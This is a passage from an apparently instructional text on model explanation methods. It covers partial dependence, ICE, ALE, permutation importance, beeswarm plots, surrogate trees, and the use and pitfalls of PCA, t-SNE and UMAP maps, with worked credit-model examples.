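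But a true counterfactual can leave out almost everything about the model. When many exist, the organisation chooses which to disclose, and it may prefer one that is hard to contest. A lender that treated two ethnic groups differently could truthfully tell every refused applicant how much more income they would have needed, without mentioning that the amount depended on their group. A single applicant usually can't discover this, because it requires comparing many applicants or changing the protected characteristic in the input.

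Lists of principal reasons have a similar weakness, since a lender can meet the American rules with two accurate labels that don't tell the applicant what to change. Even without giving advice, the notices can also deter discrimination by forcing lenders to state their grounds, but only if lenders expect someone to notice a false reason, and applicants have no access to the model. CK had grounds for suspicion only because she received a good score that contradicted the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a poor score with the same account of "equal weighting", she would have had no obvious way to tell that anything was wrong.

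How much an explanation needs to contain therefore depends on who else can check the decision. A short counterfactual is easier to accept as adequate if a regulator can query the stored version of the model and compare how it treats similar people. Without that check, the applicant has to trust the lender about both the decision and the explanation.

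## Plotting the behaviour of a whole model

A regulator checking a lender's model needs to know how it treats many applicants, which calls for a global explanation. The usual ones draw the output as a curve against one feature, rank all the features, or replace the model with a few rules. Each summarises many cases at once, so it can hide a group that the model treats differently.

### Partial dependence

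A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. Friedman introduced it in 2001, and the procedure is short.

1. Choose a feature j and a grid of values for it.
2. Set the feature to the first value v in every row of the data, leaving the other columns as they are.
3. Run the model on the altered rows and average the outputs.
4. Repeat for the other grid values and join the averages with a line.

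As a formula, with xᵢ,₋ⱼ for the other features of row i,

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

In the example credit model, if everyone had low debt, 80% of people would have a risk of 0.10 and 20% a risk of 0.30, an average of 0.14. If everyone had high debt, the same two groups would have risks of 0.20 and 0.70, an average of 0.30. The partial dependence of risk on debt therefore rises by 0.16 from low to high debt.

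The chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* in Molnar's textbook recommends marking the data points along the axis, because readers may otherwise overinterpret stretches with almost no data. In Molnar's model of bicycle rentals, the curve stops falling between wind speeds of 25 and 35 km/h, probably because the training data contain few days that windy.

These plots can reveal faults that accuracy scores don't. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a prostate cancer model trained on 68,345 cases. Based on clinical experience, predicted survival should fall steadily as tumour stage, prostate-specific antigen and a grade of cell abnormality rise, but the curves for all three went up and down, even where data were plentiful. The study's accuracy measure was the same (0.77) for this model and for a version constrained to follow the expected directions.

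### One curve for each case

The rise of 0.16 averages over rises of 0.10 for people without a missed payment and 0.40 for people with one. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves separately:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

ICE curves are computed in the same way as partial dependence, but without the averaging. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves, so software can draw both from the same model outputs.

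Averaging can hide an effect. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome falls by 5 for each unit increase in one feature when a second feature is negative, and rises by 5 otherwise. The partial dependence plot of a model trained on these data was nearly flat, while the ICE plot showed one set of lines going up and another going down.

The shapes of ICE curves are hard to compare when the curves start at very different heights. A centred ICE plot subtracts each curve's value at a chosen point, usually the left end, so that all the curves are zero there. For a model of Boston house prices, the centred plot showed that older homes raised the prediction for some districts and lowered it for others. An ICE plot alone does not show which feature makes the effects differ, but colouring the curves by another feature can suggest an explanation. Colouring the Boston curves by number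 of rooms showed that the effect was positive for districts with larger homes and negative for the rest.

### Impossible cases

Both kinds of plot change one feature and leave the others unchanged, so, like a marginal baseline, they can produce cases that never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy, which this procedure would query about pregnant men.

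Suppose the example lender measures debt from 0 to 1, applicants are spread evenly across that range, and exactly those with debt above 0.8 have missed a payment. With the same formula for risk, partial dependence on debt is still a straight line that rises by 0.16. But calculating it requires predicting risk for applicants with a missed payment and no debt, who don't exist in this population.

That does no harm here because the formula gives sensible risks for them, but a flexible model might not. If it gave a risk of 0.90 to anyone with a missed payment and debt below 0.8, no real applicant's score would change, but the partial dependence at zero debt would be 0.26 instead of 0.14, and the total rise would shrink to 0.04.

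Averaging only real cases with similar debt avoids this, but it mixes the effect of debt with the effect of missed payments. The average would rise from 0.10 at no debt to 0.70 at full debt, mostly because the people with the highest debts have also missed payments.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, solved both problems by averaging small changes in the output instead of the output itself. To draw an accumulated local effects (ALE) plot:

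1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with equal numbers of cases in each.
2. For each case in an interval, calculate the output with the feature at the interval's upper edge, and subtract the output with it at the lower edge.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

Before the shift, the curve is

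ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) ]

where k runs over the intervals up to the one containing v, interval k goes from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ, and the inner sum covers the nₖ cases in it.

If debt is split into five equal intervals, the first four contain only people who have not missed a payment, and each adds 0.02. The last contains only people who have missed one, and adds 0.08. The total is again 0.16, but no query changes an applicant's debt by more than 0.2. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that ALE still queries the model slightly outside the data, though only within a bounded distance.

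Apley tested ALE on 50 datasets of 200 points each, in which two features were nearly equal and the true formula was x₁ + x₂². He trained a neural network on each dataset. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. ALE also needs only two model outputs per case, however many intervals there are, whereas partial dependence with 50 grid values needs 50.

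An ALE curve is harder to interpret, however. In the debt example it bends upwards at 0.8, although each applicant's own risk is linear in debt. The bend appears because the last interval contains different people, so the curve doesn't show how a single applicant's risk would change with debt.

Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, considers this a conceptual flaw, because part of an interaction ends up in what looks like the effect of one feature. Apley had already argued that when features are correlated and interact strongly, it is unclear whether a separate effect of one feature means anything. Grömping's objection is convincing for a model whose formula holds everywhere. It is less convincing for flexible models, because their partial dependence curves may depend on arbitrary outputs for impossible cases. She also found that both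 plots could go wrong for random forests.

Her alternative is a stratified plot, which groups cases by the correlated feature and draws a partial dependence curve for each group over only the values that occur in that group. For the lender, this gives one line with a slope of 0.10 up to a debt of 0.8 and a higher line with a slope of 0.40 beyond it. The plot shows the model accurately, but the analyst has to know which feature to group by.

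An ALE curve becomes jagged with too many intervals and loses real detail with too few. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a medical application, used 20 intervals. Categories must be put in order before ALE can accumulate their effects. A yes-or-no feature has only one interval, which contains all the data, so ALE gives the same rise as partial dependence and does not avoid impossible cases.

In the *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* chapter of his textbook, Molnar suggests drawing both a partial dependence plot and an ALE plot when features are correlated. He uses the partial dependence plot if the two look alike, because it is easier to interpret, and the ALE plot if they differ.

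### Permutation importance

Permutation importance ranks features by how much a model's performance depends on them. Following the description in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, the analyst first measures the model's score s on a dataset. They then shuffle one column, measure the score again, repeat this K times and calculate

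importance = s − (1/K) Σₖ sₖ

Data the model hasn't seen are usually the better choice, since a feature can look important on the training data just because the model has memorised noise.

The ranking depends on the score. If the example credit model's risks are correct, shuffling has these average effects.

| Measure | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in squared error of the predicted risk | 0.046 | 0.020 |
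| Fall in accuracy when refusal counts as predicting default | 11 percentage points | 0 |

Debt gets zero in the second row because it never changes a decision. In the first row, the two scores add up to 0.066, but shuffling both columns independently raises the error by only 0.059. Shuffling either column destroys the interaction between them, so both scores include the interaction's contribution.

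Correlated features can distort the scores in either direction. In a scikit-learn example, every feature of a breast cancer classifier looks unimportant, because the model can get nearly the same information from the columns that weren't shuffled. Hooker and Mentch found the opposite effect when they simulated an outcome from ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, those two ranked above three others with the same true effect, and often above one with a larger effect, because shuffling forced the models to extrapolate to combinations absent from the training data. In linear models, the features ranked in the correct order.

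One remedy is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. Borgonovo and colleagues do this after transforming each feature to a normal distribution, which keeps the new values within the observed range. The resulting score reflects only the information unique to that feature, so two near-duplicates can both score low even if the model relies heavily on them. For a deployed model, it often makes more sense to shuffle related features together and report one score for the group.

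Even a correct importance score applies to only one model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, 2018) proposed reporting the range of a feature's importance across all models of a given type that predict about equally well. That range is useful to a researcher asking whether the outcome can be predicted without the feature, but someone auditing a lender needs the score for the model that lender uses.

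### Beeswarm plots

A beeswarm plot, also called a SHAP summary plot, shows the Shapley values for many predictions together. Each feature has a row, and each case has a dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the feature's Shapley value for that case, and its colour shows whether the feature's own value is high or low. Where many cases have similar Shapley values, their dots pile up and make the row thicker.

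For the example credit model, with the whole population as baseline, the dots would be at these positions.

| Applicant | Share of dots | Missed payment row | High debt row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 40% | −0.055 | −0.065 |
| High debt only | 40% | −0.085 | +0.065 |
| Missed payment only | 10% | +0.22 | −0.14 |
| Both problems | 10% | +0.34 | +0.14 |

A bar chart would show only the average absolute values, 0.112 for the missed payment and 0.080 for debt. The beeswarm plot also shows that the missed payment has a large effect on a few people. In the debt row, the dots for high debt form two groups, at 0.065 and 0.14. This suggests an interaction with another feature, but the plot doesn't show which one.

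*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) argues that a single importance number does not distinguish the size of an effect from how common it is. In its model of mortality, high blood protein ranked low overall but greatly raised the predicted risk for some individuals, who appear in the plot as a long tail of dots. A feature that adds 0.50 to the risk of one person in a hundred has an average absolute value of about 0.01. If the software plots just the top features, it may leave this one out.

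Unlike permutation importance, Shapley values for a model's output don't measure accuracy. A feature that the model uses badly can have a wide row.

### Global surrogates

A global surrogate, often a small decision tree, imitates the complex model across the whole dataset. The analyst runs the complex model on the data and then trains the tree to predict its outputs instead of the real outcomes. *TREPAN*, an algorithm described in lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024), grows the tree first at the branch with the highest value of

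share of cases reaching the branch × (1 − share on which tree and model agree)

A branch with 5% of the cases and 50% agreement scores 0.025, so it comes before a branch with 20% of the cases and 90% agreement, which scores 0.020.

The usual measure of fit compares the surrogate's outputs g with the model's outputs f:

R² = 1 − Σ(g − f)² / Σ(f − mean of f)²

A tree that splits the example population only by whether a person has missed a payment predicts a risk of 0.15 for those who haven't and 0.50 for those who have. It reproduces every decision, but its R² for the risk is only 0.66. Its errors are 0.05 for accepted applicants and 0.20 for refused ones, so it is least accurate for the people most likely to want an explanation.

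Overall agreement can also overstate how well a tree matches the lender's decisions. A tree that accepts everyone agrees with 80% of those decisions but with none of the refusals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes calculating agreement separately for each class when classes differ in size.

A high R² can also leave errors that matter. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model built surrogates for 32 clinical models just by querying them, typically in about 16 minutes. The surrogates were least faithful for neural networks, where R² averaged 0.923 and the average difference in log-odds was 0.269, so the odds were off by a factor of about 1.3.

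A useful report on a surrogate therefore gives several figures:

- the size of the tree and whether it imitates scores or decisions;
- R² or agreement on cases not used to fit the tree, since *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) warns that such a figure isn't directly comparable with one from the fitting data;
- agreement for each class, and the typical and largest errors for important groups;
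- how much the surrogate changes when refitted to resampled data, a check that *φ-Table* (2025) reports alongside fit.

None of these figures shows that the surrogate predicts real outcomes well. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found linear surrogates that closely matched a neural network but missed its gain in accuracy over simpler models. Some predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

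### Choosing a plot

| Question | Plot | Visible signs that it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How does the average output change with one feature? | Partial dependence | The curve continues where there are few data marks; the ICE curves have different slopes; the ALE curve has a different shape |
| Does the effect differ between cases? | ICE, preferably centred | Curves extend far from the dots marking each case's real value; there are too many lines to tell apart |
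| What is the average local effect of a correlated feature? | ALE | The shape changes with the number of intervals; a bend disappears when cases are grouped by another feature |
| Which features does performance depend on? | Permutation importance | An accurate model has scores near zero for every feature; the order changes with the score or between shuffles |
| Which features move the output most, and for whom? | Beeswarm | A low-ranked row has a long tail; dots of one colour form separate groups; the plot omits lower-ranked features |
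| Can a few rules imitate the model? | Surrogate tree | The fit is poor on new cases or in one class; the first splits change when the data are resampled |

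## Projecting high-dimensional data onto a page: PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

The plots above suit features that have names, such as debt. An activation vector can contain hundreds of unnamed numbers, and readers would learn very little from a separate curve for each. Analysts often reduce the vectors to two dimensions instead and plot them as points. The usual methods are principal component analysis (PCA, early twentieth century), t-SNE (2008) and UMAP (2018).

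### What the points represent

A map of a model's inputs places cases by their features, so it describes only the data and would look the same if nobody had trained the model. The distances on the map may not measure the kind of similarity the reader has in mind. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) mapped photographs of 40 people, ten of each, by comparing pixels. Some people's photographs split into two groups, usually because the head faced a different way or the expression was very different.

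A map of activation vectors shows how one layer of a network represents its inputs. In *FADEx*, Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026) took an image classifier fine-tuned on 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs and mapped the 512 numbers its last convolutional layer produced for each photograph. Cats and dogs mostly formed separate groups, but a few small clusters contained both animals, in photographs that prominently showed grids and wire fences. A different layer could have given different clusters.

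A map of attribution vectors places cases according to the reasons for their outputs. The example credit model shows how much this can matter. Here, its attribution vectors are the Shapley values calculated with the whole population as the baseline.

| Pair of applicants | Distance between inputs | Distance between attribution vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem / high debt only | 1 | 0.13 |
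| Neither problem / missed payment only | 1 | 0.29 |
| Missed payment only / both problems | 1 | 0.30 |
| High debt only / both problems | 1 | 0.43 |

A map of the inputs shows the four kinds of applicant at the corners of a square. A map of the attributions shows the two kinds that get their loans closer together, because debt has little effect without a missed payment. Analysts can also group attribution vectors to look for faults that affect many cases.

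### PCA: the directions of greatest variance

PCA describes each case by its position along a few directions, chosen so that the positions vary as much as possible. It first subtracts each feature's average from that feature's values. A direction is a list of weights u whose squares add up to 1, and a case x has the position uᵀx along it. The variance of these positions is uᵀSu, where S is the covariance matrix, which has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere.

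To maximise uᵀSu while keeping uᵀu = 1, set the derivative of uᵀSu − λ(uᵀu − 1) to zero. This gives

Su = λu

so u must be an eigenvector of S, a direction that S stretches without turning. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ shows that the variance along u is λ, the eigenvalue. The best single direction is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The best direction at right angles to it is the eigenvector with the next largest, and a map uses these two as its axes.

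Suppose a lender records debt, number of loans and age, and scales each to a variance of 1. Debt and number of loans have a correlation of 0.8, and age is unrelated to both.

| Direction | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Debt plus number of loans, each with weight 0.71 | 1.8 | 60% |
| Age | 1.0 | 33% |
| Debt minus number of loans, each with weight 0.71 | 0.2 | 7% |

The map retains 93% of the variance, but two applicants of average age can land on the same spot even though they are 2.8 units apart in the data. This happens when one has debt one unit above average and a number of loans one unit below, and the other has the reverse. If the lender's model relies on debt per loan, the map has discarded the information the model uses.

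A high share of retained variance can also come from poor scaling. If the lender measured debt in units ten times smaller, its variance would be 100. The first direction would then be almost entirely debt and would retain 98.7% of the variance on its own.

PCA drops some directions and leaves the rest as they are, so distances on the map can be too short but never too long. Its axes can also be interpreted, because their weights show how much each feature contributes. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) recommends PCA or similar linear methods over UMAP when this kind of interpretation is essential. PCA's main limitation is that it concentrates on keeping very different cases apart. If the data lie along a curved surface, there may be no flat projection that keeps close neighbours together and everything else separate.

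### t-SNE: matching neighbour probabilities

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, tries to keep each case's neighbours close to it. It begins by turning distances in the data into probabilities. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between cases i and j,

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all cases other than i. This is the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour if the chance fell with distance along a bell curve of width σᵢ.

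The user sets σᵢ indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for point i. Perplexity is 2^H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the probabilities. For example, a point might have three others at distances of 1, 2 and 3.

| Width σ | Probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.49, 0.33, 0.18 | 2.8 |

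For each case, the software searches for the curve width that gives the chosen perplexity, so cases in dense regions get narrow curves and isolated cases get wide ones. It then combines the two conditional probabilities for each pair into one value, pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n, where n is the number of cases. This guarantees that even an outlier has some effect on the result.

The next step is to define similarity on the page. If yᵢ and yⱼ are the positions of the two points,

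qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs. The numerator follows a Student t-distribution, which has much heavier tails than a bell curve. For a pair to have 1% of the similarity of two coinciding points, a bell curve exp(−d²) would put them 2.1 units apart, while the t-distribution puts them 9.9 units apart.

The extra room is needed because a page has too little space for moderately distant neighbours. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions, but multiplies the area on a page by only four. Ten dimensions can also hold 11 points all the same distance apart, while a page can hold only three. An earlier version of the method, which used bell curves on the page too, tended to crush the groups together in the middle.

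t-SNE then moves the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the q values match the p values:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Drawing near neighbours far apart, with p = 0.10 and q = 0.01, adds 0.23 to the sum that t-SNE minimises. Drawing distant cases close together, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.10, changes it by −0.02. The sum penalises this second error indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and excess similarity given to one pair leaves less for the others. Minimising the sum therefore preserves near neighbours much more than large distances.

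The original software starts with all the points in a small random cloud and moves them repeatedly, as if a spring joined each pair. A spring pulls if p exceeds q and pushes if q exceeds p. For the first 50 of 1,000 rounds, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every p by 4, which they called early exaggeration. The q values can't match such large targets, so the points form tight clumps with empty space between them. Whole clumps can then move past one another into a better arrangement before the software restores the true p values.

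On 6,000 images of handwritten digits, t-SNE separated the ten digits almost perfectly without using their labels. In a related test, a classifier that copied the label of the nearest point had an error rate of 5.13% on the two-dimensional map and 5.75% on the original 784 pixels, so the map preserved the neighbours that mattered for recognising digits. The map is weaker evidence about the gaps between groups. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the strength of clusters in the data can't always be inferred from a t-SNE map.

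### UMAP: laying out a neighbour graph

UMAP stands for uniform manifold approximation and projection. McInnes and colleagues derive it from topology, but the software builds a network of cases joined by weighted edges, called a graph, and lays it out on a page.

To build the graph, it finds the k nearest neighbours of each case. If ρᵢ is the distance from case i to its nearest neighbour, the edge from i to neighbour j has the weight

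w(i→j) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

and the software chooses σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. For three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. The nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1 however far away it is, so every case has a strong link to at least one other, including an extreme outlier.

An edge can have different weights in its two directions. UMAP combines weights a and b into a + b − ab, which is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. Weights of 0.41 and 0.17 become 0.51.

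On the page, the similarity of two points at distance d is v = 1 / (1 + αd^(2β)). The software fits α and β to a curve that stays at 1 up to a chosen minimum distance and then falls. It looks for positions that minimise the cross-entropy between the weights w and the similarities v, summed over pairs:

Σ [ w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v)) ]

The first term pulls linked cases together, and the second pushes unlinked cases apart by directly penalising placing them close together. For example, two cases with no link (w = 0) and a similarity of 0.9 on the page add 2.3 to the sum. Computing this for every pair would take too long, so each time UMAP pulls a linked pair together, it pushes one of the two points away from a few randomly chosen points. UMAP usually starts from a layout calculated from the graph instead of random positions.

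UMAP has two main settings. The number of neighbours, k, sets the scale of the structure that UMAP captures. Small values show fine detail but can break the data into pieces. When McInnes and colleagues mapped points spread evenly at random through a cube, small values of k made random gaps look like structure. Larger values show more of the overall layout but average out the detail. The minimum distance, or min-dist, controls how tightly points can pack on the page. McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially an aesthetic choice, so a reader shouldn't interpret a group's compactness without knowing the min-dist value.

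### Choosing between them

| | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly preserves | Variance across the whole dataset | Near neighbours | Near neighbours |
| Meaning of the axes | Weighted sums of features | None | None |
| Differences between runs | None, except that an axis may flip | Random starting positions | Random sampling and approximate neighbour search |
| Increase in time when the cases double | About twofold | Fourfold in the original version | About 2.2-fold |
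| Placing new cases | Built in | Needs an extension | Needs an extension |

McInnes and colleagues timed several programs on a laptop, using 70,000 images of digits. UMAP took 87 seconds, a fast version of t-SNE took 292 and a more standard version took 1,450. They also used data on a million cells to compare each method's maps of samples with its map of all the data. UMAP's map of a 5% sample was closer to its full map than t-SNE's map of a sample of any size was to its own. UMAP's inventors obtained these results with 2018 software, so the results are better evidence about those programs than about the methods in general.

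The same paper argues more cautiously that UMAP preserves more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE does. Part of that advantage may come from UMAP's starting layout, which is based on the graph and so already reflects the overall arrangement, unlike a random layout. A higher perplexity also helps t-SNE preserve this arrangement. openTSNE's *Parameter guide* compares perplexities of 30 and 500 on the same data. The higher value shows the global structure better, but it can obscure local detail and takes about six minutes instead of one and a half.

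PCA is a sensible first projection because it takes little computation and its errors are easy to describe. t-SNE or UMAP is worth adding to look for small groups of similar cases, but neither is suited to judging how far apart two groups are.

### Adding new cases from a deployed model

A deployed model keeps receiving new inputs, and its operator may want to see where they fall on a map of earlier ones. With PCA, the operator subtracts the old averages and applies the old weights. Standard t-SNE has no such formula, because it computes positions only for the inputs it started with. Running it again with the new inputs included moves all the points, so the old and new maps are not directly comparable.

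One solution is to train a neural network that takes a case's features and outputs its position. Parametric t-SNE trains such a network on the t-SNE objective. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes a parametric version of UMAP and a progressive version for data that arrive in a stream.

Chang, Zikry and Allen (2026), in *MEDAL*, start from a finished map, made by any method. They train an encoder e that reproduces each case's position z, together with a decoder g that tries to recover the original features x from that position. The two networks minimise

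λ × average of |e(x) − z|² + average of |x − g(e(x))|²

with λ large enough for the encoder to match the map almost exactly. Chang and colleagues discard training runs that miss this target, since the decoder's errors would otherwise mix what the map lost with what the encoder got wrong.

An encoder assigns a position to any input, however strange, and so does PCA. In the example with debt, loans and age, a new applicant of average age whose debt is three units above average and whose number of loans is three units below would land in the middle of the PCA map, among the most ordinary applicants. Yet the applicant is more than nine standard deviations from the average along the direction that the map dropped. Reconstructing the record from the map reveals the problem, because the result is average in every respect and doesn't match the original. Chang and colleagues use the decoder's error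 in the same way, judging that the map represents new cases poorly if their errors are systematically larger than those of held-out cases from the original data.

They also use the error on held-out cases to choose a method and its settings. This is better than choosing the most attractive map, but it favours maps from which a network can recover the features, so an analyst who cares most about keeping neighbours together might prefer another map.

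If the operator retrains the model itself, its activation vectors change, and even a saved PCA projection may no longer fit them.

### A procedure for making a map

1. Choose inputs, activation vectors or attribution vectors according to the question, and record the model version, the layer and how the cases were selected.
2. Scale the data. Columns with different units usually need dividing by their standard deviations. Numbers from a single layer share a scale, and dividing each one by its spread can magnify units that barely respond to anything.
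3. Choose a distance. Ordinary straight-line distance suits scaled tables. Cosine distance ignores a vector's length and compares only its direction, so it treats (1, 1) and (10, 10) as identical. McInnes and colleagues used it for word vectors.
4. Draw a PCA map and note the share of variance it retains. For t-SNE, it is common to reduce the data with PCA first. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30 directions, which saved time and removed some noise. UMAP can often skip this step, and McInnes and colleagues found one set of images on which PCA destroyed much of the structure.
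5. Try several settings, such as perplexities from 5 to 50 for t-SNE, or small and large numbers of neighbours for UMAP. Decide beforehand how to choose among the results, for instance by the error on held-out cases.
6. Repeat the chosen setting with different random seeds and on subsets of the data. Rotate, shift and rescale the maps to line them up before comparing them, because a map that is merely upside down has not changed.
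7. Colour the points only after fitting. If labels played no part in the layout, a group that turns out to be all one colour is evidence about the data. UMAP also has a supervised version that uses the labels to place the points, which makes such a group much less informative.
8. Save the positions, settings and seed with the picture.

Van der Maaten and Hinton saw little harm in picking the best of several runs, since the aim is to see structure in the data at hand rather than to predict new cases. This is reasonable if the best run is the one with the lowest objective value, but riskier if the analyst picks the one with the most striking clusters, because those clusters may not appear in other runs.

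### Explaining why a point lies where it does

PCA's weights explain its axes, but t-SNE and UMAP offer nothing comparable, so researchers have adapted post-hoc methods to explain the maps themselves. Artelt, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *Why Here and Not There?*, use counterfactuals. They look for an altered case x′ that differs little from x but lands at a requested position y′, by minimising

|x − x′|₁ + C × |φ(x′) − y′|₂

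where φ is the function that places cases on the map, the first term adds up the absolute changes and C sets how much a miss matters. After finding one answer, they block the features it changed and search again, to get a varied set.

Suppose an applicant is of average age, but their debt and number of loans are both two units above average. Moving this person to the centre of the PCA map requires the two values to add up to zero. The search could lower debt by four units or, if debt is blocked, lower the number of loans by four. Both answers are correct, but they describe combinations that hardly ever occur, because debt and number of loans are closely correlated. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that their main method can't guarantee plausible cases. Choosing x′ from real records guarantees them, but usually changes many more features.

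In one demonstration, they simulated a fault in one of 29 pressure sensors in a water network, which produced an outlier on the map. They computed the changes in sensor readings needed to move the outlier to the position of each normal point, then added up the changes for each sensor. The faulty sensor had the largest total.

Their broader tests are harder to interpret. They altered three features of a case and checked whether a set of three explanations included them. With parametric t-SNE, the explanations included nearly all of the altered features. But each explanation changed about a third of all the features on average, with almost no overlap, so together the three covered nearly every feature. With an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, the explanations for breast cancer data were much shorter and included only 13% of the altered features.

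Artelt and colleagues' main method needs an explicit function φ, which standard t-SNE lacks. Meneses and colleagues avoid this requirement by using the arrangement of a case's real neighbours. They fit a linear formula that predicts each neighbour's displacement on the page from its feature differences, giving closer neighbours more weight. The formula gives each feature an importance score and an arrow showing which way the point would move if that feature increased. It also measures how much the map stretches the neighbourhood.

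On a map of handwritten digits, removing the 15 highest-scoring of 64 features from images of zeros and redrawing the map largely broke up the group of zeros. Removing the features chosen by a rival method, LXDR, had much less effect on the UMAP map. The scores share a weakness with gradient times input. Both multiply by the feature's value, so a feature with a value of zero scores zero. If the data are centred, an applicant of average age would score zero for age, even on a map whose vertical axis is age.

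Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, train a network to copy a finished map and then apply methods such as integrated gradients to the network. On a t-SNE map of immune cells, the highest-scoring genes in the B-cell region included two well-known B-cell markers. Jung and colleagues point out that the network may reproduce every position without using the features the way t-SNE did, so strictly the scores explain the network rather than t-SNE. They also tried an older method that computes gradients directly from the t-SNE objective. Their implementation took 14 hours on small digit images and returned scores near zero, although Meneses and colleagues list the method as fast.

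All of these methods explain positions on a map rather than the model's decisions. In the map of cats and dogs, the scores of Meneses and colleagues confirmed that features related to fences and grids had drawn the mixed clusters together, but the classifier's final layers might not use those features. Finding out would require covering the fences in the photographs and checking whether the classifier's scores for "cat" and "dog" change.

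## Judging what a two-dimensional map shows

When a t-SNE map of activation vectors shows tight groups of points separated by white space, an analyst should check whether the original vectors form those groups before trying to explain them. Both t-SNE and UMAP can produce clear groups from data that barely have any.

### Strong and weak clusters can give the same map

The silhouette score measures how well separated groups are. For one case, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The case's score is

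(b − a) / max(a, b)

and a dataset's score is the average over all cases. It is close to 1 for compact groups that are far apart, about 0 for groups that are barely separate, and negative for groups that overlap.

Suppose four points form two pairs, with a distance of 1 within each pair and 3 between points from different pairs. Every point has a = 1 and b = 3, so the score is 0.67. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes the squared distances from 1 and 9 to 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and about 10.39. All four points are now almost equally far apart, and the score falls to about 0.04.

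Adding 99 to every squared distance d² makes no difference to t-SNE. It multiplies every term exp(−d²/2σ²) in the neighbour probabilities by the same factor, exp(−99/2σ²), which cancels when t-SNE divides by the total. The table uses σ = 2.

| | Distance within a pair | Distance between pairs | Probability of picking the partner | Probability of picking each other point | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
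| Original data | 1 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| After adding 99 | 10 | 10.39 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

t-SNE can match these probabilities exactly in two dimensions by placing both points of each pair at the same position, with the two pairs 1.31 apart. The resulting map has a silhouette score of 1, whichever dataset it came from.

Bergam and colleagues proved that for any dataset with a positive silhouette score, and any lower positive score, there is another dataset with that lower score and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. To demonstrate this, they took data on 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers, and built an "impostor" dataset that kept the order of all the distances between cells but made the distances nearly equal. The two t-SNE maps were practically indistinguishable, although the impostor's clusters were much weaker.

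An impostor built this way needs 2,637 dimensions, so anyone who knows the real data have 50 columns can rule it out. But distances tend to become nearly equal in data with very many dimensions, and activation vectors can have thousands. Reducing the data with PCA first doesn't fully solve the problem. The cancellation is no longer exact, but Bergam and colleagues still got similar maps from datasets with very different scores.

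UMAP has a similar weakness. Its edge weights depend on each distance minus the distance to the nearest neighbour, so adding the same amount to every distance (rather than every squared distance) leaves the weights unchanged. UMAP produced much the same clusters for the impostor cells as for the real ones, but in different positions.

### Small changes can redraw the map

Adding 9,999 instead of 99 to the squared distances gives distances of 100 and about 100.04. Pairing the same four points differently before adding 9,999 would change each distance by at most 0.04%, but t-SNE would then draw different pairs.

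Bergam and colleagues proved that for any two maps t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, there are two datasets, as similar as one likes, that lead to them. When they changed the squared distances between 200 points that were all equally far apart by about 1% at most, they got strikingly different maps.

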